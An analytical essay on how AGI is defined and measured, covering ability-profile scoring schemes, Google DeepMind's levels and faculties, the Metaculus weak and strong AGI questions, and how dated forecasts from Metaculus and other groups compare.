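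Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree about the danger. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The choice of average also doesn't affect which systems reach 100%, since each of these averages is 100% only when every score is. The choice does matter at a lower threshold, such as the 95% in Khoja's forecast. A system could reach 95% with half marks for memory storage, so anyone using that threshold should also set a minimum for each ability.

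### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

The 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme rates systems on a grid of performance and generality (narrow or general) instead of setting a single pass mark. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, summarises the upper levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. General systems from around 2024 are only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

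The grid makes claims about AGI more precise by separating achievements as different as "Emerging AGI" and "Expert AGI". But it has the same problem as a simple average, since a system could be an expert at most tasks and hopeless at the rest, including everything that requires lasting memory. Checking what counts as "most" also requires an agreed list of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

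In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied more of the missing detail with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

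In the proposed method, testers first give the system private tasks that an independent body has checked. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten faculties, the testers record the percentage of people that the system beats. They keep the ten results separate so that a high score on one faculty can't hide a low score on another, but they still have to combine the tasks within each faculty.

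Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would be. A system with this profile would be more evenly capable than most people.

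So far the framework is a plan, and the published profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Google DeepMind released a narrower test, "Humanity's First Exam", in November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes the test as checking whether a model answers simple questions consistently when someone repeats or slightly changes them. Consistency is easy to overlook in a profile. A model that answers each version of a simple question correctly 98% of the time would get all ten versions right only 82% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

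### Do human tests measure the same things in machines?

In one working-memory item, the test-taker repeats a short sequence, such as "dog, 7, apple, 3, chair", in order. For a person who has just heard the sequence, this measures how much they can hold in mind. A language model still has the whole sequence in its input when it answers, so its task is more like copying from a page. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this is less informative than the same result from a person.

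Psychologists can also predict a good deal about someone from a few pattern puzzles, because human abilities are correlated. That prediction could fail badly for a machine, as GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues answer this part of the objection well by testing each ability directly and giving reasoning no extra weight, even though it strongly predicts other abilities in people. The copying problem remains, and the only remedy is to redesign the affected items for machines.

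Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give it ten points, so a company might raise a model's "AGI Score" just by running it on faster chips.

### Weights, bodies and tools

Equal weights lead to some strange comparisons. Moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as planning. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed without being able to retain new information. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, while doubling the weights of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise it to 66%.

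Physical skill raises the same problem in a more extreme form. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities out of the list of 16. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a score that also draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but gives sensory and motor skill half the weight, so a system with no such skill could get at most 50%. The theory can't settle whether AGI needs a body, so whoever designs the score has to decide.

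In the "Levels of AGI" scheme, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. Burnell and colleagues include motor control under generation but don't say how much it should count.

Tools can completely hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A developer can make up for poor memory storage by putting months of notes into the model's input, which Reynolds describes as a way to "fake persistence". Letting the model search the internet can make up for unreliable recall. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from the tests of long-term memory storage and hallucination.

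Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the complete system with its built-in tools, but they admit that a history quiz taken with internet access measures searching rather than memory. The surrounding software can greatly affect a system's score, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Testing without tools suits a researcher who wants to know what a model can do by itself, while an employer will learn more from testing with them. For memory, a judge can run the tests both ways and publish both results. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that relying on long inputs will fail for work that builds up over days or weeks. A judge can check this by giving the system a few weeks of real work, letting it use its notes, and then asking about a decision from the first day.

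## Reaching a verdict and reading the forecasts

Unlike a profile of abilities, which can be partly complete, a Metaculus question stays open if even one of the four criteria is unmet. A judge can record results in a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each criterion, and mark each cell "shown", "failed" or "untried". A system qualifies by demonstration when every cell in its row reads "shown". The unified-system clause forbids combining results from different rows. An "untried" cell leaves the matter open and shouldn't count as a failure.

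By early December 2026, the verdict on both questions was "not shown", because no system had demonstrably passed every test for either one. On the strong question, leading models had passed the exam, but nobody had published a qualifying coding score, the result of a two-hour adversarial Turing test, or evidence of a robot building the Ferrari. On the weak question, a leading model could almost certainly solve the pronoun problems and the SAT paper, but nobody had shown one exploring Montezuma's Revenge within the time limit or passing a Loebner-style test. Only building the car looked clearly beyond the systems of the day. The other results may have been missing because nobody had run the tests.

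### The slowest criterion sets the date

The strong question requires a system to meet all four criteria, so the answer depends on when it meets the last one. If AI could pass the exam in 2023 and the coding test in 2026, but couldn't build the car until 2031, the answer would be 2031 at the earliest, even if exam scores improved in the meantime.

Forecasters don't know these dates, so they have to combine probabilities. Suppose each of the four criteria has an 80% chance of being within reach by a certain year. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the same advances bring either all four or none, the chance is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if no two criteria ever fail together, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

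The chance for the strong question is probably between 41% and 80%. Better language models help with the exam, the coding problems and the conversation, so AI should pass those three tests at about the same time. The car also depends on grippers, touch sensing and practice with real parts. If the three written and spoken tests are passed or failed together, with an 80% chance of passing, and the car has an independent 80% chance, the joint chance is 64%. With 95% for the three tests and 50% for the car, which seems closer to the situation in 2026, it is 47.5%. Raising the 95% to 100% would add only 2.5 points.

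Median forecasts are especially easy to misread when a test requires meeting several criteria. If four independent criteria each had an even chance of being met by 2030, the chance of all four being met by then would be only about 6%.

Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 suggest that people expected the strong question's car-assembly criterion to take the longest to meet. The median date was 10 May 2029 for Barnett's long Turing test with expert judges and in 2033 for the strong question. The exam and coding thresholds already looked reachable, so car assembly presumably accounts for most of the four-year gap. The comparison is rough, since only 175 people had forecast the Turing test and about 1,800 the strong question.

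People disagree more about the weak question. One Manifold user bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in 2023 that the Turing test was the hardest criterion because it is the only one with an opponent. This is a good point, since judges can learn new tricks as models improve, while an SAT paper stays the same.

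### Able but unproven

An AI may have an ability for years before anyone proves it in the form that Metaculus specifies. The two-hour Turing test is the most likely to go unproven, because it is expensive to run and there is no obvious customer for the result. The Loebner Prize, which held the shorter version, no longer exists. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous", although its five forecasters had given a median of July 2031. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters and closed at 60%, but was still unresolved in December 2024.

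Developers also train their models not to pose as people. A typical assistant says it is an AI when asked, and refuses dangerous requests in a recognisable tone. A judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, because a person would be more likely to laugh or seem baffled than to give a short lecture on why they won't answer. A persona prompt can hide some of this, but a company may not want to release a version of its model that spends two hours pretending to be human. A developer that could easily build such a version but hasn't done so has no existing system to put forward for the test.

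Developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks because they move on to harder ones. These missing scores are the easiest to fill in, because anyone with paid access to a leading model could test it on the 3,000 interview problems in APPS and publish the score.

Delays in testing can also change the answer, because developers withdraw old models. Since the date of the first public description counts, a model described in 2026 that passed its last test in 2028 could make the answer 2026. But if its developer had withdrawn it by then, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, testers would have to use a newer model and the answer would be 2028, even though the technology would be the same in both cases.

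On the strong question, a developer can bypass all of this by credibly stating that its system meets the criteria. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim AGI before the end of the year, and a question on whether OpenAI would claim it for GPT-5 resolved "No". Eleven months later, OpenAI's president was saying that AGI had arrived. Such claims may become common, so judges need a rule for them. A reasonable rule would require the developer to name one version of one system, give a result for each of the four criteria, and let outsiders repeat at least the cheap tests.

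Forrester defined AGI carefully before declaring that it had arrived, but it offers no evidence on the Metaculus criteria. It points out that it wrote its definition down in August 2025, a year before the declaration. The definition required software that learns new skills, collaborates and builds its own tools, and Forrester expected the first stage between 2026 and 2030. Writing this down in advance is a real defence against the charge that it changed its definition to fit the result. But the definition has no tasks or pass marks, and Forrester is a consultancy, so its announcement isn't a developer's statement either.

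### The forecasts, copy by copy

A Metaculus forecast changes constantly, so a quoted date means little unless the writer says when the forecast was recorded. The table uses dated copies of the two questions. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the others come from Metaculus' own pages. "Wait" is the time from the date of the copy to the median forecast date.

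| Date of copy | Weak question: median | Wait | Strong question: median | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 23 months | – | – |
| February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 years |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 19 months | – | – |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | 22 months | October 2033 | 8.0 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
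| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 years |
| 6 December 2026 | – | – | 15 April 2030 | 3.4 years |

The largest changes came earlier. Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the weak median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The strong median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031.

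The 2023 forecast's median date, January 2026, has passed without a resolution, but that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, because half the probability was on later dates. In the copy of 26 October 2026, the strong forecast was widely spread, with its middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters therefore put a quarter of the probability after October 2036, which a headline about "AGI by 2030" leaves out.

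The middle half of the weak forecast began on 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was made, so forecasters put at least a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. This can be reasonable, because a system already announced could later turn out to qualify. Some of that probability may also have come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts.

### Why the weak date slipped while models improved

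In the roughly 17 months between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 18 months later, so the forecast remained about two years away. Models improved greatly over the same period. A forecast date can move later because time passes without the event occurring, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

In January 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify before 10 September 2025, a 50% chance before 11 December 2026 and a 75% chance before 5 October 2029. If they had learned only that no system had qualified by September 2025, their new median should have been the date that splits the remaining 75% in half. The original forecast put 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the probability before that date, and a smooth curve through the three published dates places it near the end of 2027.

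The actual median in September was April 2027, four months later than before. The passage of time alone should have delayed it by about a year, so other news had evidently made forecasters more optimistic. By the same calculation, the median in June 2026 should have been around the start of 2029, but it was June 2028. The slip in the weak date is therefore compatible with growing confidence in AI.

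Between February and October 2025, the median forecast for the strong question moved three and a half years later, when the passage of time alone would have moved it by about a year. About 300 more people had joined by then, and they may have held different views. Expectations probably mattered too, because a forecast can move later even in a year of rapid progress if people had expected faster progress.

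Other forecasters provide some evidence of this. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports a shift towards later dates after exceptionally fast progress in 2025, which had seemed quite plausible, didn't come. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, "AI 2027". They later raised this figure to about 75%.

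Both medians moved earlier after June 2026, the strong one by almost three years. The appearance of GPT-6 Astra in September is a plausible reason, but the Metaculus pages don't establish the cause. The pages include a list of "key factors" that users propose and vote on, but it is a poor guide. In February 2026 the list marked reliable long runs by AI agents as making AGI later and a collapse in funding as making it earlier, presumably because some users had misread the labels.

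### Objections to the questions themselves

A common objection is that the criteria are only indicators, and that a system could meet all of them without being general. A developer could train one neural network on Winogrande problems, SAT papers and Montezuma's Revenge. Because the same network would do every task, it would have no specialised sub-systems for the unified-system clause to exclude, but it could still be useless at anything else.

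Defenders reply that the clause also describes a system "applicable to many problems", which this network wouldn't be. The critics are right that the wording doesn't explicitly forbid training for the tests, so much depends on how strictly a judge applies that phrase. The Turing test gives some protection, because a network trained on three narrow tasks would fail a serious conversation. A judge can add more protection by giving any candidate a few tasks that aren't on the list.

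Bettors on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system which eventually resolves the strong question won't deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will decide, partly by considering whether the system has some basic limitation that stops it from running a company or developing medicines. Only seven people had traded, with play money, so the figure reflects little more than the opinions of a few people.

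80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the strong question as both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so AI might do most remote work before any system qualifies. It is too lenient because it doesn't test long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. These criticisms are compatible, because many definitions of AGI don't require robotics, while nearly all require the abilities the question leaves untested. The second criticism is more serious, because someone who cares only about office work can ignore the robotics requirement but can't tell from any of the listed results whether a system could complete a month-long project.

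Forecasters may also be predicting their own idea of AGI rather than the question's criteria. The weak question's limit of ten SAT papers helps to check this. Hardly any leading model can satisfy the limit, so someone forecasting the literal text should expect a long wait. A median less than a year away suggests that most forecasters either haven't read the limit or expect Metaculus to overlook it. Expecting Metaculus to overlook it would be sensible, since Metaculus awards points for predicting how a question resolves. But points are a weak incentive on a question that may stay open until 2200.

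In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast put the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the strong question. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, the two forecasts are inconsistent unless many people think a superintelligence could exist before any system can satisfy the strong question, perhaps because that question requires assembling a model car.

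Meeting the criteria also doesn't establish when AI will change the economy. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of successful forecasters, makes this point about the adversarial Turing test. Judges might still be able to identify a machine long after it had transformed the economy. Or a machine might pass and change very little, because regulation kept it out of work or it cost more than the people it would replace. The commenter would prefer forecasts of economic growth. Growth is closer to what most people care about, but it comes late and has many causes, so it would be a poor measure of what a particular system can do.

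### Other definitions and other forecasters

Forecasts made in 2026 for something called AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2050. The table also includes a 2022 tournament because two groups in it answered exactly the same question.

| What has to happen | Forecasters | When they answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | Metaculus | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Strong question | Metaculus | December 2026 | April 2030 |
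| AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI that outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical jobs, at limited cost | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
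| Two-hour Turing test, exam, coding and Montezuma's Revenge | Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 |
| The same | Experts | October 2022 | 2046 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's figures. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of forecasting short-term questions. To count, an AI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists, so the forecast includes the time it takes to convince them.

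The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. When the two medians are combined this way, the chance reaches 50% in the second half of the 2050s.

The panel seems to have been too cautious about the near future. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Software is only one occupation, but all the panel's answers predate the models released that autumn.

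The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts a lot of weight on one uncertain estimate for one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast considered plausible, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by then. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

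Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had also changed the project's dates in April. Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought such an AI would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, not three. A forecast can therefore get earlier partly because the forecaster expects the same milestone to need less ability.

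Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) claims that most disagreements about AGI dates are about definitions, not technology. The table only partly supports this. The best way to see the effect of a definition is to keep the forecasters the same. On 26 October 2026, the two Metaculus medians were three years and two months apart. The survey of AI researchers shows a far larger gap, 69 years, between the forecasts for machines doing every task and for the full automation of labour, but this may not be a real effect of the definitions. 80,000 Hours notes that an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, and suspects that respondents either expected people to keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, or hadn't thought the questions through.

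The choice of forecasters matters even when the definition stays the same. In the 2022 tournament described by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters gave dates 14 years apart for identical criteria. Those criteria were close to those of Metaculus's strong question, but they included playing Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling a model car. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament as using the same definition as Metaculus, despite this difference. The superforecasters' median was 2060, later than the strong question's 2040, even though the tournament's criteria didn't require a robot.

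Different definitions can't be the main reason for the gap between the expert panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's either. Both describe AI that can do every kind of office work. The project sets the higher standard, since it requires AI to beat top experts, yet its date is about two decades earlier. The panel's conditions on cost and agreement might explain a few of those years. Most of the rest must come from different views about how fast AI will improve, particularly whether AI that does AI research will speed up its own development.

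A reader who needs a date should start with the condition that matters for their decision. Someone training as an accountant can ignore the model car test and look at forecasts about non-physical work, while the owner of a repair workshop has more reason to follow forecasts about robots. Both should then compare forecasts from at least two groups who answered at about the same time.
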